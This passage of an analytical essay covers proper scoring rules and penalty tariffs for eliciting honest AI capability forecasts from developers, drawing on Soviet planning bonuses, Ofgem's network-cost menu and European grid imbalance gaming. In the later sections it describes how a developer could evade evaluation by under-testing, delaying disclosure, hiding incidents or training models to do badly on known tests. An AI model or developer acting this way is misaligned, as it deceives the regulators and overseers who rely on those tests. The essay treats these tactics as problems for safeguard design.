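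If the regulator knows only a range for the stake k, it can set the tariff for the midpoint and raise both charges by the same amount. An error of d in its estimate of k shifts the level by d/(a + b), so larger charges reduce the effect of the error. Suppose k is between 0 and 3. The tariff of 4 and 1 is right for the midpoint, but the report could still be anywhere from 12 to 47 months. Charges of 16.5 and 13.5 also satisfy a = b + 2k at the midpoint, and they keep the level between 45% and 55% and the report between about 22 and 26 months. However, the expected penalty for reporting the median rises from 34 to 272.

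The problem is worse if the regulator does not know which way the developer's interests push the forecast. As the last section described, a developer may want an early date for its investors and a late one for its regulator. If the tariff corrects for the weaker incentive, it adds to the bias. Without evidence about which is stronger, equal charges for early and late errors are the safer choice for eliciting a median.

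Many stakes are also lump sums triggered at a threshold rather than amounts that accrue each month. Suppose the regulator requires special safeguards from any developer whose forecast is under 18 months. Under the tariff of 4 and 1, with no other stake, reporting 18 months instead of 12 raises the expected penalty from 24.7 to 27.1. The developer can therefore avoid the safeguards by accepting about 2.3 more units of expected penalty, the same as the penalty for a capability that arrives ten weeks later than forecast. The increase is small because expected penalties of this kind are nearly flat around the best report.

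When the safeguards cost a lump sum, L, the penalty must also be a lump sum. The regulator can charge 5L if a developer avoids the safeguards by forecasting a later date and the capability then arrives within 18 months. A developer that minimizes its average cost will then claim the exemption only if it thinks the chance of arrival that soon is below 20%. In the example, the developer thinks the chance is 36%, so accepting the safeguards costs it less on average.

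### The Soviet bonus of 1971

Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce, because a low target was easier to meet. Their planners had the opposite problem from a regulator that fears a developer's forecast date for safety is too optimistic. In 1971 the planners introduced a bonus that depended on both the target and the output. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), worked out which target this bonus led managers to choose.

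The planners first gave the factory a tentative target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates, α, β and γ. The factory could then raise or lower the target, which raised or lowered its planned bonus by β per unit. At the end of the period, the factory received α for each unit above its chosen target and lost γ for each unit below. The rates had to satisfy α < β < γ, and the official guidelines set α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above β.

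Suppose the tentative target is 100 units with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and the rates are 7, 10 and 13 roubles. A factory that knows it can make 120 units receives 1,140 roubles if it keeps the target of 100, and 1,170 if it overreaches and chooses 130. It receives the most, 1,200 roubles, if it truthfully chooses 120.

If the factory is uncertain, its best target is the one that output has a probability of

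(β − α) / (γ − α)

of falling below. This is the Dutch formula in other letters, with the day-ahead, surplus and shortage prices in the places of β, α and γ. With rates of 7, 10 and 13 the level is 50%. Raising γ to 20 lowers it to 23%, so the factory chooses a target that it has a 77% chance of meeting.

The formula for the developer's stake also has the same form, with k = β, a = γ and b = −α. The Soviet planners in effect gave managers a stake in high targets to offset their wish for low ones.

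Weitzman recommended setting the rate β to what a unit promised in advance is worth to the planner, α to what a unit that arrives unexpectedly is worth, and γ to the damage when a promised unit is missing. The factory then chooses the target that is best for the economy as a whole. Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed the rates in this way.

Managers still had a reason to hold back, because planners tended to base the next plan on recent results. A factory that did conspicuously well could expect a more demanding plan later. Fixing the rates for five years at a time weakened this "ratchet" but did not remove it. Risk-averse managers would also choose lower targets than the formula implies.

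Weitzman had no results to report, so his paper supports the algebra but gives almost no evidence of how managers behaved. The scheme was compulsory for every enterprise, but some firms reportedly had trouble understanding it, and some planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed. Weitzman also suggests using it in contracts where a government wants to know early what a project will cost, such as an experimental nuclear reactor. British regulators later tried something similar on a large scale.

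### Ofgem's menu for network companies

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, decides how much the regional monopolies that run gas and electricity networks may collect from customers. It bases this on forecasts of the companies' spending, but the companies know far more about their costs than Ofgem does. A company that forecasts too much spending may get a generous allowance and keep part of what it does not spend.

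From the mid-2000s, Ofgem tried to remove that temptation with the information quality incentive. Each company chose one column from a menu of terms by filing its spending forecast. The ratio of that forecast to Ofgem's own assessment of efficient spending determined the company's allowance, the share of any overspend it would bear or underspend it would keep, and an upfront reward or penalty. The allowance gave Ofgem's figure a weight of 75% and the company's 25%.

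The figures below are from the 2015 to 2023 menu for local electricity networks, as reproduced in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's ruling in *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015). Ofgem's assessment is set at 100, and the last four rows give the company's total gain or loss.

| Company's forecast | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
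| Share it bears or keeps | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Allowance | 97.5 | 100 | 102.5 | 105 | 107.5 |
| Upfront reward | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −1.8 | −3.9 |
| Result if it spends 90 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Result if it spends 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Result if it spends 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| Result if it spends 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 | −9.6 |

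Suppose a company expects to spend 100 but forecasts 120. Its allowance is 105, and it keeps half of the 5 it does not spend, which is 2.5. The upfront penalty of 1.8 reduces that to 0.7. The company would have earned 1.7 with an honest forecast. Without the upfront payments, it would have earned 2.5 by inflating its forecast and nothing by forecasting honestly.

In every row, the company does best in the column that matches what it spends. A company that spends less earns more whatever it forecast, so it also has a reason to be efficient.

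Except for rounding, a company that forecasts x and spends y under the menu loses 0.0025 × (x − y)². An error of 10 in either direction costs 0.25, an error of 20 costs 1 and an error of 30 costs 2.25. This squared-error penalty is proper for the mean, so a company that cares only about its average profit and can't influence Ofgem's assessment should forecast its expected spending, whereas a Soviet factory should have chosen a quantile.

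### What companies forecast under the menu

Companies nonetheless forecast too much. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), slides for an industry workshop, reports that some forecasts were as much as 23% above what the companies by then expected to spend. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be genuine savings.

Spending was often below the allowances as well, although Ofgem had already cut most forecasts before setting the allowances. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), a consultants' report, found that most network companies were on course to underspend. Ofgem's *RIIO transmission annual report 2017* (2017) put the expected underspends for electricity transmission at between 4% and 12%. The trade magazine Utility Week reported that gas distributors expected to spend £15.5 billion out of £17.6 billion. It attributed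 the difference partly to efficiency, wrong estimates of costs such as replacing iron pipes, and mild winters.

These figures don't show how much of the gaps came from inflated forecasts and how much from savings or luck. But luck should also have produced some large overspends, and most of the gaps benefited the companies. Whatever the mix of causes, the scheme did not prevent systematic overestimates.

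One likely reason is that inflating a forecast cost companies little. Under the menu for gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost only £0.3 million compared with what it would have received for an honest forecast. The slides propose a stronger menu that would have raised this loss to £2 million. Even under the stronger versions that Ofgem tested, a forecast 15% too high would have cost about 1% of total spending.

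### Why Ofgem replaced it

Small penalties matter more when a forecast can influence the figure it is compared with. In the consultation version of its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem conceded that its view of costs was not wholly independent of the companies'. In the 2015 round, for example, it had drawn its benchmark from the companies' submissions.

A calculation (not Ofgem's own) from the menu above suggests that a company would need very little influence over Ofgem's assessment to profit from exaggerating its forecast. Suppose a company that expects to spend £100 million forecasts £110 million. If Ofgem's assessment stays at £100 million, the company loses £0.25 million. If the inflated forecast raises the assessment by £0.4 million, the company breaks even, and if it raises the assessment by £3 million, the company gains about £1.6 million.

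Ofgem gave other reasons too. Companies might forecast high, accepting a lower expected profit to reduce the risk of overspending. The menu was hard to explain inside a company, and Ofgem had seen no evidence that companies paid the staff who prepared forecasts for being accurate. Some companies disagreed, arguing that the menu would have worked better if Ofgem had published it before they filed their plans. One said that it had at least led to better outcomes than no incentive.

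Ofgem had also changed the terms after companies filed. It had planned that a company whose forecast and spending both equalled Ofgem's assessment would earn no extra reward. After receiving the plans for 2015 to 2023, it further cut its own figures, so no company still subject to the menu was eligible for a reward. It then moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9, which by its own estimate cost customers about £290 million.

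British Gas, which pays the networks' charges, appealed. It pointed out that a later change could not improve plans that companies had already written, and that companies would expect the same leniency next time. Ofgem answered that companies would lose faith in the scheme if even the best forecasts earned nothing. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the CMA partly upheld the appeal on this point and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

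Both sides had a point about incentives. Adding the same sum to every column doesn't change which forecast is best. But if companies expect the regulator to add more whenever forecasts are high, they have less reason to keep their forecasts low.

Ofgem dropped the menu in the final version of its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019). On costs it could check independently, it let companies keep about 50% of any underspend and made them bear the same share of any overspend. On other costs, the share was 15%. It also charged companies a penalty of 10% of any poorly justified costs it removed from their plans. Oxera (2021) notes that local electricity networks, most of which had rates of 53% to 58%, moved to the same range of 15% to 50%.

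Under the later schemes, Ofgem judges the evidence for a forecast more than its accuracy. In its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), Ofgem chose to score plans on completeness, cost and quality, though some companies asked for the old menu back. Oxera (2025) reports that six of eight companies earned a reward and that Ofgem allowed 85% of the spending companies had requested, compared with 84% in the previous round. This is little evidence that requests have become more modest, and nobody can check the requests against actual spending for years. Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) covers local electricity networks from April 2028. In announcing the rules, Ofgem explained that companies will have to justify all proposed spending against engineering evidence and benchmarks.

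### Deciding when the capability has arrived

Network companies produce audited accounts of what they spent. The regulator in the months-to-capability example has to define an outcome that can be checked as reliably before it can charge a developer for forecasting it wrongly. It must specify whether an internal model counts or only a released one, how much computing the model may use, and who runs the test. It must also fix the length of the tasks, because at the four-month doubling time that Anthropic reported in June 2026, requiring tasks four times as long would postpone the capability's arrival by eight months.

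The penalty also depends on how often the capability is tested. If an outside evaluator runs the test every six months, the capability may have existed for almost six months before anyone records it. At 4 units per month, that delay could change the penalty by up to 24 units, about as much as the developer's whole expected penalty.

The capability might also never arrive. The regulator can set a final date, say month 60, and treat a later arrival, or none at all, as if it happened then. This changes the mean arrival time but not the best report of 12 months, because arrivals after month 60 are later than the forecast either way. A cap on the payment does change the best report. If the developer never pays more than 20 units, its penalty stops growing once the capability arrives more than 5 months early or 20 months late, and its best report drops from 12 months to about 10.

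The regulator should publish these rules with the tariff, before the developer reports, and not change them afterwards. The British dispute over a shift of 2.9 points suggests that a later change could attract a lot of lobbying.

### The size of the penalty and who pays it

If the developer has no outside stake, can't influence the outcome and cares only about its average payment, doubling both charges does not change its report. If it does have a stake, the size of the charges determines how far that stake moves the report. Suppose each month of postponed safeguards saves the developer between $0 and $30 million. If one unit is worth $10 million, this is the earlier case in which k was between 0 and 3. The charges that kept the report within about two months of the median in that case imply an expected penalty of about $2.7 billion.

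The regulator could return most of that as a fixed payment, agreed before the developer reports. This payment does not change which forecast is best for the developer to report, but few governments would want to pay an AI company billions of dollars for a forecast. Reducing the developer's stake in the forecast is cheaper. The regulator could keep the forecast secret from investors until the outcome is known, or base the safeguards on its own tests so that the developer's forecast no longer determines when they start.

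A fine on the company may not affect the people who write the forecast, which was one of Ofgem's complaints about its menu. A regulator could ask developers to tie part of those people's pay to the score. k would then also have to include their personal stakes, such as shares in the company.

The tariff must also specify who receives the fines. A regulator that kept them would profit from errors it certified itself, and so would have a reason to resolve doubtful cases against the developer. TenneT avoids this by passing its balance on to grid users. The regulator could also use the fines of inaccurate developers to pay accurate ones. Ofgem proposed a shared pool of rewards in 2018 but dropped it after companies objected that they could not predict their share and would stop cooperating with each other. Competition for rewards could also discourage cooperation between AI developers, whom the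 EU's Code of Practice encourages to draw on jointly made forecasts.

### Whether a developer may decline to forecast

If forecasting is voluntary, the tariff drives away the least certain developers, because they expect larger penalties. For the same median, the lowest expected penalty a developer can achieve is about 25 units with a log standard deviation of 0.8, compared with about 12 units with 0.4. Uncertain developers may be the ones whose forecasts a regulator most needs, and experience with company earnings forecasts suggests that many firms would rather say nothing than risk a penalty.

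TenneT treats a missing programme as zeros, and the regulator could similarly treat a missing forecast as a forecast of "now". A developer that files nothing would then pay 1 unit for every month until the capability arrives. Its expected payment would be 33 units, compared with 24.7 if it filed its best report. Whatever the developer believes, the expected payment from filing its best report is never higher than from filing nothing, because it could file "now" itself.

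This fails for a developer that wants to look close to a breakthrough. With a stake of −1, its best report is "now", so it loses nothing by not answering. For such a developer, the regulator needs a separate charge for not answering. Ofgem has a charge like this for incomplete plans. In the first version, it was 0.5% of allowed spending, regardless of what the company would have forecast.

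## When the forecaster can influence the outcome

A forecaster can also lower its penalty by changing the outcome to match its report. A grid operator usually welcomes this when a wind farm trims its output to match its programme. But if an AI developer changes the outcome to match its capability forecast, it gains a good accuracy record while the regulator learns little about what the developer believed or what its models can do.

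### Deviating to help the grid

The wind farm's owner can also profit by deliberately deviating from its programme. On Tuesday afternoon the programme is fixed, but the owner can still turn the turbines down. If the imbalance price is −€100 per MWh and the owner cuts output from the programmed 25 MWh to 15 MWh, it receives €1,000 for its shortage and keeps what it earned on the day-ahead market. The price is negative because the grid has too much power, so the cut helps. Deviating from a programme to help the system, without a request from the grid operator, is called passive balancing.

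Firms need current information to do this, and TenneT publishes minute-by-minute figures, along with the most extreme bid prices in use. But the Dutch grid operators do not approve of every deliberate imbalance. In 2026, the data company Montel Energy argued that firms use the list of bids to decide whether to cover their open positions. Netbeheer Nederland replied that knowingly leaving an imbalance in place breaches the grid code. The distinction between acceptable and unacceptable imbalances is hard to enforce because a firm that reacts to a live shortage can have the same meter readings as one that planned its surplus the day before.

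Belgium has relied on passive balancing since 2012, when its grid operator, Elia, replaced two imbalance prices with one. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) reports that under the two-price system, firms whose deviations were helping the grid returned to their own programmes during extreme imbalances, which made matters worse. Under the single price, heat and power plants at greenhouses began following Elia's live figures and provided up to 200 MW of support that Elia had not planned. Larger firms joined in 2013, after Elia changed its contracts to ease their fear of liability.

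By 2024 Belgium had about 4.5 times as much wind and solar capacity as in 2012, yet its contracted reserves had stayed about the same. Tolstrup and colleagues attribute this partly to passive balancing. How much it contributed is doubtful, because by their own figures Germany halved its reserves while wind and solar grew sixfold, even though its rules do not formally allow passive balancing. Researchers mostly attribute the German reduction to a busy short-term market and better forecasts. German firms may be balancing passively too, since a single price rewards it regardless of the rules.

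### Too many helpers

Firms see the published figures late and can't see each other's reactions. If the grid has a surplus of 100 MW and ten firms each cut output by 30 MW, the surplus becomes a shortage of 200 MW. Operators of slow power stations would see new figures before they had finished adjusting, but a battery can finish adjusting before the next update.

Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated this for Belgium with minute-by-minute data from 2023. They added batteries that discharged at full power when the published price was above one threshold, charged at full power when it was below another, and otherwise did nothing. The price reached the batteries two minutes late. Each reaction changed the system's imbalance, which changed the reserves Elia needed and therefore the next price.

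The cost of balancing fell by about 12.5% with 200 MW of batteries, but rose again with more, and from 450 MW it was higher than with no added batteries. The batteries still made money at that point, so their owners had no financial reason to stop. The settlement could not correct this either, because it charges firms based on the average imbalance over each quarter-hour. Minute-to-minute imbalances grew, but the swings cancelled out within each quarter-hour, so the average barely changed.

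The 450 MW limit depends on the simple rule, because owners who anticipated each other's reactions would overshoot less. Bruninx and colleagues also left out exchanges of reserves with other countries. But the Dutch swings of 1 GW show that real installations can react together in this way.

Dual pricing in state 2 discourages overshoot, but not reliably, because firms learn the state too late. The speed limit that Netbeheer Nederland proposed in 2025 would apply directly to the installations. The grid operators did not expect it to be enough, and were also considering switching off the live figures during swings or publishing them every 30 seconds. Trade associations objected that slower reactions and later data would weaken a system that had kept reserves low for years.

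Passive balancing can also ease a national imbalance while causing local congestion, which the imbalance price does not cover. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports unexpected peaks at several Dutch substations in late 2023 and early 2024, some lasting for hours. Firms that all react to the same national price may overload a local cable, though wrong forecasts and TenneT's own reserves can do so too. The paper proposes a less generous price for deviations that add to local congestion, which reduced the peaks in a simulation of part of the Dutch grid.

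### Making the imbalance worse for a minute

A firm with a battery may be able to worsen the price on purpose and then collect it. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-layer model to look for such opportunities. In the upper layer, a firm with a 10 MW battery that stores 20 MWh chooses its power for each minute to maximise its profit. In the lower layer, the grid operator covers the remaining imbalance with the cheapest bids, which set the price. The battery's net energy over the quarter-hour is fixed, so the firm can gain only by choosing when to charge and discharge. The paper compares the most profitable schedule with one that spreads the same energy evenly.

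During one quarter-hour on the evening of 25 March 2023, the Belgian grid had a slight surplus. The battery helped by charging at an average of 2.6 MW. But in minute 7, when Elia was already calling for the largest reduction, the battery discharged at full power. Elia then had to accept more extreme bids, and the price for the whole quarter-hour fell from −€84.75 to −€351.26 per MWh. Because the price was negative, the firm was paid €351.26 for every MWh it had absorbed.

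The paper puts the gain at €692.90, which appears to be four times the correct amount. Charging at 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour takes 0.65 MWh, so a price difference of €266.51 per MWh is worth about €173. The paper's other figures do take the quarter-hour into account.

In a second Belgian case, the battery discharged in the first minute to trigger a slower kind of reserve, which then stayed on until the end of the quarter-hour. This let the battery charge at an average of 8.9 MW without turning the surplus into a shortage. The firm made €195.30, whereas the even schedule would have caused a shortage and lost the firm €304.60.

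Under the Dutch rules, a firm can also influence the regulation state. On 26 January 2023, from 17:00 to 17:15, TenneT was calling for less power. A battery charging evenly at 5.7 MW would have absorbed more than the surplus in several minutes, forcing TenneT to call for more power as well and producing state 2. The firm would have paid €133.50 per MWh for its shortage. The battery instead kept the state at −1 and the price at −€255 by pausing whenever the system was near balance and discharging in minute 6 to trigger an extreme bid. The gain was €550.39. In another Dutch example, the battery made the imbalance worse in almost every minute and still profited.

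These quarter-hours were selected, and the modelled firm knew every minute in advance, so the study does not show how much a real firm could earn or whether any firm has tried. Price manipulation is also illegal in EU energy markets. Vermeulen (2025), in *Balancing Markets*, used a different model that also assumed perfect foresight and found similar opportunities, with more of them when the system's imbalance was large. Triggering an extreme bid moves the price more under the Dutch method, which uses a marginal price, than under the Belgian one. Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling every five minutes, or counting the minutes in which a firm actually helped.

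The meters in these examples are accurate, and the grid operators read them. The firm gains because the settlement depends on a summary, the net energy over fifteen minutes, and the firm can behave badly during that time in ways the total doesn't show. A capability forecast has the same weakness if a regulator settles it by one date or one test score.

### What an AI developer can postpone

In the previous section's example, the developer forecast 12 months, although its median was 24, because the charge was 4 units per month for early arrival and only 1 for late arrival. That calculation assumed the developer would wait for the outcome without trying to influence it.

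Suppose the developer can instead postpone the recorded arrival, losing c for each month of delay. If c is below 4, it loses less by postponing than by taking the penalty for an early arrival, so it will hold the capability back until the forecast date. Its loss for an early arrival is then c per month instead of 4, and its best report moves to the quantile at level 1/(1 + c). The table uses the same lognormal belief as before.

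| Cost of postponing by a month | Best report | Chance that the developer postpones | Average postponement when it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 12 months | 0% | None |
| 2 | 17 months | 33% | 6 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 50% | 10 months |
| 0.25 | 47 months | 80% | 26 months |

In the last row, a regulator that wanted early warning gets a forecast of almost four years, with an 80% chance that the developer makes the forecast come exactly true.

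Repeated exact hits would be suspicious, because under this belief no month has more than about a 3% chance of being the arrival month. An honest developer would hit the exact month twice in a row less than once in a thousand tries. An examiner could therefore detect this manipulation much sooner than ordinary shading, unless the developer deliberately missed by a few months.

### Caution, testing and disclosure

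The cost of postponing depends on what the developer postpones. It might delay the training run itself, which is real caution that a regulator may welcome, but this is expensive. At $10 million per unit, postponing by a month saves $40 million in penalties. For a company with Anthropic's revenue of about $5.7 billion a month, a delay that cost even 1% of a month's revenue, about $57 million, would lose more than it saved. The caution would also end on a date the developer had chosen, after which each further month would cost it $10 million and give it a reason to hurry.

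A developer can postpone a capability's recorded arrival by testing less, which also saves money. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing each task in a single attempt, attempts are independent, and a task counts as complete if any attempt succeeds. The model would complete about 49% of the tasks with three attempts at each, and about 59% with four. If the threshold is half the tasks, the developer can keep the model below it by stopping at three. It could also give the model fewer tools or less time, or skip the test. None of this changes what the model can do, but the developer itself may not find out, in which case a penalty meant to prevent surprises would make one more likely.

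The developer can also test thoroughly and disclose the result later. If the outcome counts only when the developer publishes it, the developer can postpone publication with almost no penalty. Counting only released models creates a similar gap, because the developer can use a model internally for months before release. METR could review Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic gave it access.

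A profit-maximising developer would use the cheapest of these methods first. A higher charge for early arrival is therefore likely to reduce testing and disclosure before it slows training, unless the regulator blocks the cheap methods. This is a prediction based on incentives, since no regulator has yet imposed such a charge on an AI developer.

### Scores that do not reward harm

An ordinary proper score can reward a forecaster for causing the event it predicted. Suppose a developer reports a 70% chance that one of its models will cause a serious security incident within a year. Under the Brier score, the developer's penalty is 0.09 if the incident happens and 0.49 if it does not, so once it has filed the report, an incident would lower its penalty by 0.40.

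Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, studied how to reward forecasts without rewarding forecasters for causing harm. Their examples include a market on terrorist attacks, where terrorists could profit from their own attacks, and an internal market on whether a product will ship on time, where employees could profit by sabotaging it. They describe all the proper scores under which a forecaster never gains by making things worse for whoever runs the scheme.

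For a yes-or-no event, one such score is the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 if the event happens. The added penalty does not depend on the report, so honest forecasting is still best. A developer that reports 70% gets a total penalty of 1.09 if an incident happens and 0.49 if not, and an incident never lowers its total, whatever it reported.

The protection is expensive when there are many forecasters, because each one might be able to cause the event and so needs enough at stake to be deterred. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, the scheme can cost on the order of n times as much as one without this protection.

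The remedy also assumes that the regulator knows which outcomes it prefers and can observe what happened. The second assumption is weak for AI, because a developer may be able to hide an incident. The extra charge removes the reward for causing harm but increases the reward for hiding it. A developer that forecasts a 10% chance of an incident and then hides one lowers its penalty by 0.80 under the plain Brier score and by 1.80 with the extra charge.

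To stop the developer from gaining when a capability is recorded late, the regulator could charge it 4 units for every month until the capability is recorded, regardless of its forecast. The developer would then no longer gain by concealing the capability, but it would also no longer gain by delaying it out of real caution, and it would have a new reason to build it sooner. A payment based on the recorded date is the same whether the capability does not exist yet or exists but has not been reported.

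### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster that takes no other action may still influence the outcome through its report. If a developer forecasts a high risk of an incident, the regulator may order precautions that make the incident less likely. Let f(r) be the probability of the incident after a report of r. An honest forecast must be a fixed point of f, meaning that r = f(r), so that the forecaster still believes the number after announcing it.

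Suppose that when the developer reports a probability r, the true probability becomes f(r) = 0.4 − 0.4r. The fixed point, where the report equals the true probability, is 29%. But under the Brier score, the developer minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 33%, which lowers the true probability to 27%. The slight exaggeration triggers more precautions, which make the event more predictable and so reduce the expected penalty.

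The result is worse when a forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely. A prediction that a developer will automate its research by 2028 may attract the money and staff to do it. The table shows the expected Brier penalties for f(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r, whose only fixed point is 50%.

| Report | Probability after the report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
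| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only honest report has the highest expected penalty. The developer does equally well by announcing 0% or 100%, so even a small outside stake will determine which outcome the developer helps bring about.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse forecasts that influence their own outcomes in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They show that the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5–10%. For yes-or-no questions where the report's influence is limited, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as the designer likes to a fixed point, which is a report that matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

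To see how, let G(r) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes r and has no influence on the event. For the Brier score this is −r(1 − r). If the best report is not 0% or 100%, it satisfies

f(r) − r = −f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r).

The left side is the error in the report. It is larger when the report strongly affects the event's probability (f′) or a change in that probability is worth a lot to the forecaster (G′), and smaller when the score penalizes inaccuracy heavily (G″). A designer can make the ratio G′/G″ small everywhere by choosing G(r) = e^(−kr)/k with a large k, which makes the error f′(r)/k. In the example with precautions, k = 10 reduces the error from 6.7 percentage points to 4, and k = 100 reduces it to 0.4.

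However, G″ also determines how much the forecaster loses by being slightly wrong. With k = 10, that loss is about 150 times smaller at a probability of 50% than near zero. With k = 100, a developer that believes the probability is 50% has practically no reason to report it accurately. The formula also assumes that the developer knows how its report will affect events and has no outside stake.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no score can do the same in general for questions with more than two possible outcomes, so there is no general fix of this kind for a forecast of the arrival date. Splitting the date into several yes-or-no questions for the same developer does not avoid the problem.

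### Reducing the developer's control

Since no score solves these problems alone, the regulator has to limit what the developer can influence.

Independent measurement works best against weak testing and late disclosure. An outside evaluator that tests every large model, including unreleased ones, raises the cost of the lowest-cost method in the table of postponements. If that cost rises from 0.25 to 4, the best report falls from 47 months to 12. The evaluator needs a legal right to access the models, because otherwise a developer can postpone the result by refusing access. It should also vary its test dates so that developers can't plan to finish training just after a test. Developers could still delay the development itself, which is the one form of postponement a regulator may not mind.

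If the developer runs the tests, the regulator can fix in advance the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and the time allowed. In the earlier example, a rule of ten attempts per task would prevent the developer from stopping at three. The developer then forecasts the result of a defined procedure, which makes the outcome easier to check. But a fixed procedure becomes less informative over time. Users may find better ways to get results from a model, and a developer can train its models to do badly on a test it knows. The regulator therefore also needs open-ended tests, and it should leave these out of the score so that the developer faces no penalty for a surprising result.

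Another option is to ask about the whole field, for instance when any developer's model will first pass the test. Only the leading developer can postpone that date, and only until the next developer's model passes. If five developers' dates are independent and evenly spread over 60 months, the average gap between the first and the second is 10 months, so the leader still has considerable control. If the dates are spread over 12 months, the gap is 2 months. The question therefore works best when developers are close together. The regulator also loses some of the information it wanted, because a developer knows more about its own next model than about its rivals', and a forecast for the field does not identify who will need safeguards first.

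Forecasters outside the company can't delay its training or weaken its tests, so the regulator can score them with an ordinary proper scoring rule. They know less than the developer, but the regulator can partly make up for this by giving them the evaluator's results and the developer's past estimates. It has to exclude people who own shares in the company or work for a rival. It should also keep the forecasts from the public until the outcome is known, because a published forecast from anyone can influence investors and developers. The regulator's own response can still change the outcome. If it plans to act on a high forecast, it can ask for the probability under the existing safeguards and score the answer only if those safeguards stay in place. But a forecaster can then avoid being scored by reporting a number high enough to make the regulator act. To prevent that, the regulator would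 sometimes have to leave the safeguards unchanged after an alarming forecast, which few regulators could justify when the danger is serious.
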